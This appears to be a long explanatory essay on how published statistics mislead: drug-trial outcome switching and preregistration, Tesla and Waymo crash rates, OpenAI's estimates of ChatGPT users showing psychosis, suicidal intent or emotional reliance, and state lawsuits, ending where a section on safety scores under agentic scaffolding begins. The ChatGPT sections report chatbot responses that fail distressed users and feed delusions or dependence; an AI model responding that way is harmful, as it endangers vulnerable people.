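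The kind of outcome changed too. Many earlier researchers measured blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing deaths. Later researchers mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events. This change in outcomes does not seem to explain much of the fall. Among the trials Kaplan and Irvin list with a clinical event as the primary outcome, roughly 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, against 1 of 21 later ones.

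A bigger problem is that the study counts a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000. Their researchers may have chosen an outcome years before registering it, or may have registered it after some data were in. Registering near the end of a trial restrains researchers much less than registering before the first patient joins.

Rasmussen, Lee and Bero compared registered and unregistered trials of cancer drugs and found less reason for optimism. *Effect of oncology trial registration on published findings* (2010), a summary of their work from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), warns that registration alone may not be enough to reduce selective reporting, and adds that most registered cancer trials remained unpublished. The fall in the heart trials therefore probably had several causes. Registration may well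 be one of them, but we cannot tell from these figures how much it contributed.

### The case against preregistration

Registration is the medical form of preregistration, and its critics make several objections that apply to both.

A registered plan may be too vague to hold researchers to it. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (2018) examined 413 registered trials and found 55 whose original primary outcomes were too poorly specified to compare with the published ones. Prieto and colleagues want researchers to state the variable, the time point, the method of assessment, the metric and how they will combine patients' results, such as by an average score or the proportion who improve. More detail would close some gaps but would require more work and more amendments.

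Researchers may also register late or ignore what they registered. Of the 251 COVID-19 trials that Kapp and colleagues found, researchers had registered 140 before recruiting patients and 94 afterwards. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Researchers with several plans can point to whichever one fits their results.

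Another objection is that a fixed plan discourages discovery. An experienced trialist who commented on the Retraction Watch interview asked whether Goldacre would have objected to Alexander Fleming reporting penicillin's effect, which Fleming had not planned to look for. The trialist had worked on one trial for seven years and thought it wrong to stop examining publicly funded data once the planned analyses were complete. Another commenter described the burden on people running small studies. Registry staff had told them to enter data even for outcomes they had dropped as irrelevant or unfeasible.

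Goldacre answered that researchers may report anything they find, as long as they label unplanned outcomes as unplanned. A third commenter gave an example of why the label matters. If someone tests 5,000 genes for a link with a cancer, about 250 will pass the 5% threshold by chance, and readers who see only one striking gene cannot take the other tests into account.

Labelling a result as unplanned answers the objection about discovery, because the result is still reported. But readers may discount an unplanned result that is true, and some of the most important unplanned results are harms, such as the heart attacks in VIGOR. The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss. How much detail a study needs to register depends on the stakes, and a small exploratory study may need less than a large trial that will guide treatment.

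### Who compares the article with the plan

A registry makes switching detectable, but somebody still has to compare the article with the plan and act on any difference. Editors at the *New England Journal* told the COMPare team that any interested reader could do this. That journal's readers at least had the protocols for 19 of 22 trials. Editors at *Annals* said they preferred protocols to registry entries, but none of the five trials there had a public protocol from before its start. When the team asked for a protocol that the article described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

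Peer reviewers do not reliably make the comparison either. Kapp and colleagues followed 78 COVID-19 trials from preprint, the version posted before review, to journal publication, and could compare the primary outcomes in 69 of them. Switching was no less common after review, and only one journal article added an explanation for it.

Journals may reduce outcome switching by requiring registration. In *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture*, the primary outcome did not match the registry in 13 of 38 articles from journals that required registration, and in 19 of 33 from journals that did not. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it may arise because stricter journals attract more careful authors.

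Goldacre and colleagues argue that journals could do the checking with less work than outsiders. An editor who notices a discrepancy before publication can ask the authors to explain it, while an outsider has to be almost certain before accusing anyone in print. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication, which its editors said they had planned before COMPare's complaints. The COMPare team had meant to keep checking new trials after the first six weeks, but gave up because the work took so long and journals rejected most of the letters.

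## Tesla's crash statistics for driver assistance

Car makers do not register plans for their crash rates, so outsiders cannot compare the published figures with a plan, as they often can with drug trials. Outsiders have sometimes lacked even the numbers of crashes and miles behind a figure.

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed, braking and steering while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that steers. A later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, but the driver must still supervise it.

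### Missing miles in the Autosteer figures

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. In January 2017 it announced that the crash rate of Tesla cars had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation", from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles. NHTSA counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, and it compared all driving before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, whether or not drivers had switched it on.

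NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or the mileage. A research company asked for them in February 2017, but the agency refused, saying that disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position. The government released the data in November 2018, after the research company sued and a judge ruled against NHTSA's position. Quality Control Systems Corp. then repeated the calculation in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

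Comparing crash rates before and after installation requires each car's mileage at installation. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. The two readings matched for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For another 8,881 cars they differed, and NHTSA left out the miles in between. For 14,260 more, Tesla supplied only the later reading, and NHTSA counted no miles before installation.

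Suppose a car has an airbag crash at 5,000 miles and receives Autosteer at 9,000, and Tesla's next mileage reading is at 10,000. If the reading from before installation is missing, NHTSA's method leaves out all 9,000 miles before Autosteer but only 1,000 miles after it. It still counts the crash as happening before Autosteer. Across many cars, this makes the period before Autosteer look far more dangerous than it was.

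The table adds the cars in stages, using the counts that Quality Control Systems Corp. published.

| Cars included | Before Autosteer | Rate per million miles | After Autosteer | Rate per million miles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,714 with complete mileage | 32 crashes in 42.0 million miles | 0.76 | 64 crashes in 52.8 million miles | 1.21 | +59% |
| Adding 8,881 with a gap between readings | 68 in 64.7 million | 1.05 | 109 in 116.1 million | 0.94 | −11% |
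| All 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 1.33 | 192 in 235.9 million | 0.81 | −39% |

The last step brings in about 29,000 cars. They add 18 crashes but almost no miles to the period before Autosteer, and 83 crashes and 120 million miles to the period after it.

The reanalysis undermines NHTSA's claim, but it does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. Only 13% of the cars had complete data, and they had so few crashes that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.04 to 2.4. Cars that owners scrapped before Autosteer arrived never entered the data, so the earlier rate of 0.76 may be too low. Quality Control Systems Corp. also declined to vouch for the data. In its statistical model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, the opposite of what one would expect.

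The data for the second group of cars are also ambiguous. The gaps between these cars' mileage readings total about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the mileage that NHTSA counted for them before installation. Their crash rate would still have fallen unless they drove more than about 70% of those missing miles before Autosteer was installed. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that most of the missing miles belonged to cars with little recorded mileage before installation, but the data do not show how many were driven before Autosteer and how many after. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory".

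### What counts as an Autopilot crash

Tesla began publishing its own crash rates in 2018. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash for every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, against a US average of one for every 702,000. By those figures, cars on Autopilot went about nine times as far per crash as the average. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives Tesla's figure for its cars without Autopilot as one crash for every 993,000 miles. Against that baseline, the ratio falls to about 6.4.

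Tesla counts a crash only if an airbag or another active restraint deployed. This rule favours Tesla over the national average if that average includes milder crashes, but it does not by itself favour Autopilot over manual driving, since it applies to all Teslas. A Reuters investigation carried by the insurance news site Carrier Management (2026) found that Tesla had used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away for the national average. Many such crashes are too mild to trigger an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's claimed advantage fell from ten times to about three.

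Tesla defends the tow-truck data on its FSD safety page as the best match among three federal sources. One of the other two covers only fatal crashes, and about 72% of the crashes in the other involve only property damage. The choice among the three is reasonable, but the tow-truck data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have made a closer match. The company did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

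Tesla also has to decide which crashes to attribute to Autopilot. A driver who sees danger may brake or grab the wheel, which switches the software off before impact. Tesla therefore counts any crash in which Autopilot was active within the five seconds before impact. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes Tesla as saying it does this "to ensure our statistics are conservative". The rule does attribute more crashes to Autopilot than counting only those in which it was still active at impact.

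Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance if the system was active within 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla's shorter five-second window favours Autopilot because it leaves some of these crashes out of the Autopilot total. Tesla counts them as manual crashes instead, but this changes the manual rate very little because there are so many more manual crashes.

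Neither window is right for every purpose. A five-second window excludes a crash in which the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, when the car is already in a bad position. A thirty-second window includes a crash in which the driver switches Autopilot off at a motorway exit and hits a parked car 25 seconds later through no fault of the software. NHTSA uses its order to detect defects early, so it has good reason to accept some irrelevant reports.

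In an investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA could estimate when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 crashes. The hazard would have been visible to such a driver at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and more than ten seconds before impact in 19. Many drivers therefore had time to switch the system off before Tesla's five-second window began, but the figures do not show how many did so. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing its crash counts for windows of zero, five and 30 seconds.

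The comparison fleet is also much older than Tesla's. Carrier Management puts the average age of Teslas at 4.1 years and that of all US vehicles at 12.8. Most manufacturers have made features such as automatic emergency braking common since the average US vehicle was built, so a new car of almost any make should do better than the average.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes much of this problem, but the baseline can change from quarter to quarter. In figures from Electrek (2025), the average distance between crashes on Autopilot fell from 7.44 million miles in the first quarter of 2025 to 6.69 million in the second. Without Autopilot, it fell from 1.51 million to 0.963 million. The ratio of the two distances therefore rose from 4.9 to 6.9 in Autopilot's favor, even though crashes on Autopilot became more frequent.

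### Adjusting for roads and drivers

Drivers used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), transport researcher Noah Goodall estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage this explained. He used Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021 to compare Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas that had active safety features, such as automatic braking, switched on.

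Tesla had not published the mix of roads its cars were driven on, so Goodall used a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. He treated these roads as motorways. He took the difference in risk from a larger study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars, in which drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on motorways.

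In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. If f is the Autopilot crash rate on motorways, then:

23.9 = 0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f

This gives an f of 22.3. Goodall then asked what the rate would be if Autopilot users drove on the same mix of roads as the people in the larger study, with 28% of miles on motorways:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3 = 38.6

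The same adjustment raises the manual rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's crash rate was 51% lower than the manual rate before the adjustment and 22% lower after it. On average over all eleven quarters, the difference fell from 43% to 10%.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. Young drivers crash far more often than others, so Tesla's owners should have a low crash rate in any car. Reweighting the figures to match the ages of US drivers raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but much less when comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off.

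The road adjustment depends heavily on the figure of 2.01, which describes crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. For airbag crashes alone, the larger study found almost no difference between motorways and other roads, but it recorded only about nine such crashes. Tesla's figures for manual driving in 2025 show 3.5 times as many airbag or restraint crashes per mile off the motorway as on it. If 3.5 replaced 2.01 in Goodall's formula, Autopilot's crash rate would have been about a third higher than the manual rate instead of 10% lower. This estimate is unreliable because it combines figures from different years and with different definitions of a motorway, but it shows that road type could explain all of Autopilot's apparent advantage in those years.

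### The revised figures of January 2023

Tesla also changed its comparison group. Until early 2021 it reported separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features. Then it merged the two groups. In January 2023 it applied the new categories to its past reports and changed many of the old figures. It explained that it had found crashes in which no restraint deployed, crashes it had counted twice, and invalid or duplicate mileage records.

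Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, recovered the earlier figures from the Internet Archive and compared them with the new ones. Autopilot rates for individual quarters changed by between −10.8% and +12.7%, and the average fell by 3.6%. The comparison group's rates changed much more.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Original, first quarter of 2021 | Revised, first quarter of 2021 | Original, average of 11 quarters | Revised, average of 11 quarters |
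|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 48.8 | – | 48.7 | – |
| Manual, without them | 102.2 | – | 69.7 | – |
| All manual driving | – | 101.6 | – | 71.3 |

Tesla's original report for early 2021 separated manual driving in cars with safety features from manual driving in cars without them, and Autopilot had a twofold advantage over the first group. The revised report combined the two groups, and Autopilot's advantage over the combined group was 4.7-fold.

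Merging two groups should produce a rate between their separate rates, closer to the rate of the group with more miles. Goodall expected the merged rate to be close to the rate with safety features, because automatic emergency braking turns on by default whenever a Tesla starts. Instead, it was close to the rate without them, and in most quarters it was higher than both. Corrections to the data can explain why it was higher than both, but they don't easily explain why it was so close to the rate without safety features. Goodall suggests that Tesla may have classified the features in some unexpected way or left out some data. He does not accuse the company of manipulation, and he says that outsiders cannot settle the question without more information.

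### The Full Self-Driving safety page

In November 2025 Tesla published a page on FSD alone, with separate figures for highways and other roads. Both changes were improvements, because Autopilot's easy highway miles no longer counted towards FSD's record. Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, again counting a collision as major if it deployed an airbag or similar restraint. By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company.

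Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the headline used the wrong baseline. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) cites Tesla's highway figures of one major collision every 8.9 million miles on FSD, every 5 million miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and every 1.5 million miles for the US average. By these figures, cars on FSD travel 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the US average, but only 1.8 times as far as Teslas with FSD off.

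Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is the "most direct and statistically valid" one. It says it adds the US average because its cars share the road with other makes. Federal data do not separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company split the national rate in the proportions it found among its own manually driven cars. It used the same approach to estimate the national rate of minor collisions. Tesla justifies this by the size of its US fleet, which is more than three million cars, and admits that its assumptions may push the average up or down.

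Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard that supports its application for European approval, gives fuller data. It lists major collisions and miles driven with FSD on Tesla's newer hardware, by road type, in North America from January to October 2025. These figures allow three comparisons.

| Comparison group | Its major collisions per million miles | FSD's rate | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 1.18 | 0.20 | 5.9 times |
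| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.5 times |
| The same cars, with FSD's rates reweighted to their mix of roads | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1.9 times |

The adjustment in the last row is needed because highways account for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles in cars with safety features. Tesla considers the older cars the closest to the average vehicle on the road. Comparing FSD with them may interest someone replacing a twelve-year-old car, but the last row is much more useful to a Tesla owner deciding whether to switch FSD on.

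Even an advantage of 1.9 times may not be due to the software. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may take over in heavy traffic, bad weather or glare, which would leave the harder miles to manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot currently sort its fleet data by traffic, weather, time of day or manoeuvre difficulty. These factors would explain the whole advantage only if manual miles were about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same kind of road. The FSD rate also covers the software and an attentive human together, so it does not show how safely the car would drive alone.

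Koopman also points out that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Such losses make Tesla look better against a national average drawn from police reports. They matter less in a comparison between Teslas with FSD on and off, unless one group loses more reports than the other. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison could show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving, or that it isn't. This may be too dismissive of the comparison within Tesla's fleet, which avoids the problems of older cars and milder crashes, but Tesla's data do not rule out that FSD is more dangerous.

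Tesla's figures still depend on the period and the mix of roads they cover. In July 2026 Tesla reported 5.2 times fewer collisions on FSD in Europe. According to zecar, the comparison was with manual driving in Teslas with active safety features on. EVWire notes that the ratio fell to 4.1 when the distance covered grew from 65 million to 102 million km. In the US, Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. At the collision rates in Tesla's dashboard, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7%.

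NHTSA's crash reports cannot settle these questions because the agency does not collect mileage. Loupia (2026) reports in *Tesla recense 207 accidents avec l'Autopilot ou le FSD* that Tesla filed 207 reports in May 2026, the most in any month since the reporting system began, but use of the software was also growing. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to collect miles travelled, road types and the data behind companies' public safety claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also objected that Tesla, citing business confidentiality, is the only company that regularly redacts crash details from the public reports.

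### Waymo's matched benchmarks

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in 11 US metropolitan areas. According to Carrier Management, Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers in the same markets, using the same kinds of crash for both, such as those with airbag deployments or serious injuries. It also adjusts for the types of roads and neighbourhoods where its taxis drive.

An invented example shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose human drivers in a city have one airbag crash per million miles in the suburbs and three in the centre, and drive half their miles in each, so their overall rate is two. If the taxis drive 80% of their miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. Using the citywide rate of two would make the taxis look worse than they are, and would flatter a company whose taxis stayed mainly in the suburbs.

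Waymo's method avoids several of the problems in Tesla's figures. It uses the same definition of a crash for Waymo's cars and human drivers, and no driver in the car can take over on difficult stretches or just before impact. Waymo also works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Koopman cites Waymo's claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes, or 4.8 times fewer, and describes its human benchmark as much more nuanced than Tesla's. FSD's 5.9 is not necessarily better than Waymo's 4.8, because the two companies measure against different drivers.

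Matching is difficult, however, and some early studies of Waymo's cars did it poorly. Goodall's paper on road types describes a 2016 study that used the California Highway Patrol's records as a benchmark. Those records covered state and interstate roads, but Waymo was testing mostly on local streets. A 2017 study counted Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police, but only those human crashes that drivers had actually reported.

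Unreported crashes make any human benchmark uncertain. Tesla's safety page cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone are not reported to police. Correcting for this would multiply the human rate of property-only crashes by 2.5 and of injury crashes by about 1.5, so an error in the estimate could noticeably change a company's apparent advantage. Crashes that deploy an airbag are probably less affected, because they are harder to leave unreported.

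Matching by place also leaves other differences, such as the age of the cars, unless researchers adjust for them. A result from the cities where Waymo operates may not hold elsewhere.

Crash rates also omit some of the harm driverless cars can do. The senators want NHTSA to collect reports of vehicles that obstruct emergency crews, stop without warning or break traffic laws. In their letter, they cite a news report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting, and a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper headlined "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers".

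## OpenAI's weekly figures on ChatGPT users in distress

Because a mental health crisis can last for weeks, a count of people in crisis depends on how long the count runs and how often the same people reappear in it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. It covers psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and mania (abnormally high energy and mood), suicidal planning, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

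| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The total of 800 million comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who announced it earlier that month. Some users show more than one sign, so the number of different people is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million.

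OpenAI counted people whose messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency, whether or not they wanted help. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly described the 560,000 as users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help". The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's distress. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct illness, notes that the 0.07% may mix psychosis with delusions associated with AI.

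### Detecting rare conversations

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, had outside experts review its definitions, and used a system that flags conversations. Such a system trades precision (the share of flagged conversations that are relevant) against recall (the share of relevant conversations it finds). OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

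Suppose a test for that disease catches 99% of sick people and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. Among a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. ChatGPT's figures are similarly sensitive to false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for suicidal intent, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI published neither the precision nor the recall, so readers cannot tell which error is larger. It did warn that small differences in method could change the numbers significantly, and that later estimates might not be comparable.

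In a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, mental health professionals said OpenAI might be understating the risk. They pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. That range does not contradict OpenAI's 0.07%, because most of these vulnerable people are not in an emergency. But the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies, and OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis, so the figure may leave out many people with milder delusions.

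### Shares of users and of messages

The share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania is a seventh of the share of users flagged. The lower figure does not mean the problem is smaller, because people in crisis also send ordinary messages. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, there would be about five flagged messages for each flagged user. Because OpenAI rounded both shares, the number could be anywhere from two to eight.

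The same calculation does not work for suicide. OpenAI's share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while its share of messages covers "explicit or implicit" signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Including implicit signs in the share of users would probably raise it above 0.15%.

The share of users is better for estimating how many people may need help, while the share of messages is better for estimating how often the model must respond in a dangerous situation. Researchers sometimes compare figures like these even though they measure different things. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of one US medical centre's records, reports a prevalence of 0.013% and says this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. The similarity means little, because the hospital figure covers patients and depends on a diagnosis of psychosis, while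 OpenAI's figures cover weekly users and messages.

### From a week to a year

A weekly share of 0.15% is compatible with very different yearly shares. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If every user has the same independent chance each week, the share affected at least once in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 7.5%

If the same users are active all year, the share who show signs of distress at least once that year is 52 × 0.15% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected user shows them.

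| Pattern over a year | Share affected at least once | People, if the same 800 million use ChatGPT all year |
|---|---|---|
| The same people every week | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| An average of 12 weeks per affected person | 0.65% | 5.2 million |
| An average of 4 weeks per affected person | 1.95% | 15.6 million |
| An equal, independent chance for everyone each week | 7.5% | 60 million |
| Nobody affected in more than one week | 7.8% | 62.4 million |

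For psychosis and mania, the yearly share could be from 0.07% to 3.6%. The extremes are unlikely, because some crises pass and others last. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a survey that collected 185 reports of harm, found that symptoms were continuing in 30 cases and that eight people had recovered. Because people chose to respond, the survey can't be used to estimate how many weeks episodes last on average, but it suggests that many last longer than a week.

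OpenAI could settle whether the weekly flags come mostly from the same people by publishing the number of different users flagged at least once in a year, along with the number who used ChatGPT at all in that year. Even a four-week count would help, because the share would stay at 0.15% if the same people were flagged every week and rise to about 0.6% if they were all different. OpenAI would have to link sensitive flags to accounts for longer, which is a real loss of privacy, although it would need to publish only totals.

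The yearly count also needs its own denominator because ChatGPT's audience grew quickly. Mengesha and colleagues cite 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. Someone who joined in November had far fewer weeks in which to be flagged than someone who used ChatGPT all year.

The choice of October also matters. Most of the survey's respondents who dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025, before OpenAI's estimates. OpenAI gave no comparable shares for those months, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the problem was more common then.

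### Compliance on difficult conversations

OpenAI published the estimates while reporting that its 3 October update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, had greatly reduced the rate of responses that did not meet its standards. It compared the new version with the August version of GPT-5 in live use and on test conversations. Clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model. The percentages in the third column below follow from OpenAI's published compliance rates.

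| Subject | Fall in live use, from August GPT-5 | Fall on difficult tests, from August GPT-5 | Fall in clinicians' ratings, from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The figures for live use are closest to what most readers want to know, but OpenAI did not give the rates behind them. A 65% fall could be from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the ratio of good to bad responses from OpenAI's data, they had to make simplifying assumptions.

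The test scores do have a starting point, but they come from more than 1,000 conversations per subject that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and that AI models graded the answers. Both documents warn that the error rates do not represent average use, so it would be wrong to take 8% of the 560,000 users with possible psychosis or mania and conclude that ChatGPT fails 45,000 of them a week.

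Difficult tests are useful when a model already handles nearly all typical conversations well, because a test made of typical conversations would then barely show further progress. But selecting difficult cases makes a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, and it can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose two models each fail a different 1% of distressed users. On a test consisting only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's tests are less extreme, but the August model's score of 27% on psychosis and mania may partly reflect how OpenAI picked the cases.

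The two documents also define success differently. The blog post describes 92% as the share of responses that complied with desired behaviour, while the addendum describes it as the share that avoided content OpenAI's policies disallow, which sounds like an easier standard. For self-harm, the post reports a rise from 77% to 91%. The addendum reports rises from 87.4% to 93.3% for intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for instructions, and neither document explains how the figures relate. To its credit, OpenAI also listed tests on which the new version did slightly worse, including one on extremism.

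### The clinicians' ratings

More than 170 clinicians helped with the work by writing ideal responses or rating the models' answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated over 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

How good 71% agreement is depends on how often the clinicians approved responses. Two clinicians who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, which is hardly worse than 71%. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between models, so it does not explain the improvement. However, a preference for the newer model could create a difference, and OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

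Some outside evidence supports the improvement. Researchers at MIT Media Lab, who had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to a New York Times article that the lab posted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But tests of single responses can miss harm that builds up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on assessing chatbots' safety, argues that some users drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in tests of long conversations, but even these cover less time than a month of use.

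### Later figures

OpenAI made the tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard checks before release, and included them in the system card addendum for its next model, GPT-5.1. Software developer Simon Willison complained that the addendum gave "vanishingly little detail" about the tests beyond their category names.

The technology newsletter Platformer welcomed the October estimates and hoped for an update within six months or a year that would show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. Researchers were still using the October shares in 2026. *AI in Psychotherapy*, for example, applied them to 900 million weekly users and estimated that 630,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania, which assumes the share had not changed as the audience grew. Even an updated share would be an imperfect measure of the model's safety. People in distress may keep coming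 to a chatbot that answers them well, so the share could stay the same while the responses improve.

Figures from other companies are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, estimated that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). This is about 19 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it counts conversations instead of users and includes people looking for ordinary advice or companionship.

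### The state lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed suits on 14 October. The states accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety in general. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured people that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested, and that it gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of months to launch it a day before a Google release. The complaint lists five kinds of deceptive statement or omission, none of which specifically concerns OpenAI's October estimates of users in distress. In a statement carried by the radio station KIOA, OpenAI replied that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes every day and that the company works continuously to strengthen its safeguards.

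The main charge in the October suits is also that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states cite the company's assurances to parents and the age rating of 12+ or 13+ it claimed for its app. They also allege that OpenAI failed to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent sets of evidence.

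*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The period at issue may matter in court. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

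The October estimates cannot settle the dispute over teenagers, because OpenAI did not break them down by age. If one weekly user in twenty were a teenager and 1% of those teenagers showed signs of suicidal planning, that group would account for only 0.05 percentage points of the overall 0.15%.

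## A registered experiment on how test conditions change safety scores

OpenAI graded ChatGPT's answers to prepared conversations, but businesses often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up tasks, calls tools and passes text between copies of the model. Most safety benchmarks, the standard question sets behind many published scores, test the model without a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), David Gringras asked whether those scores still hold inside one.

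Gringras came to AI from medicine. In a blog post about the experiment, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he recalls a 2024 exercise in which government AI institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same maths test and got different results. The institutes traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long it allowed answers to be. Gringras thought that if medical laboratories disagreed in a similar way, it would cause a crisis, so he borrowed methods from clinical trials, including registering a plan before he collected the data.

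### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

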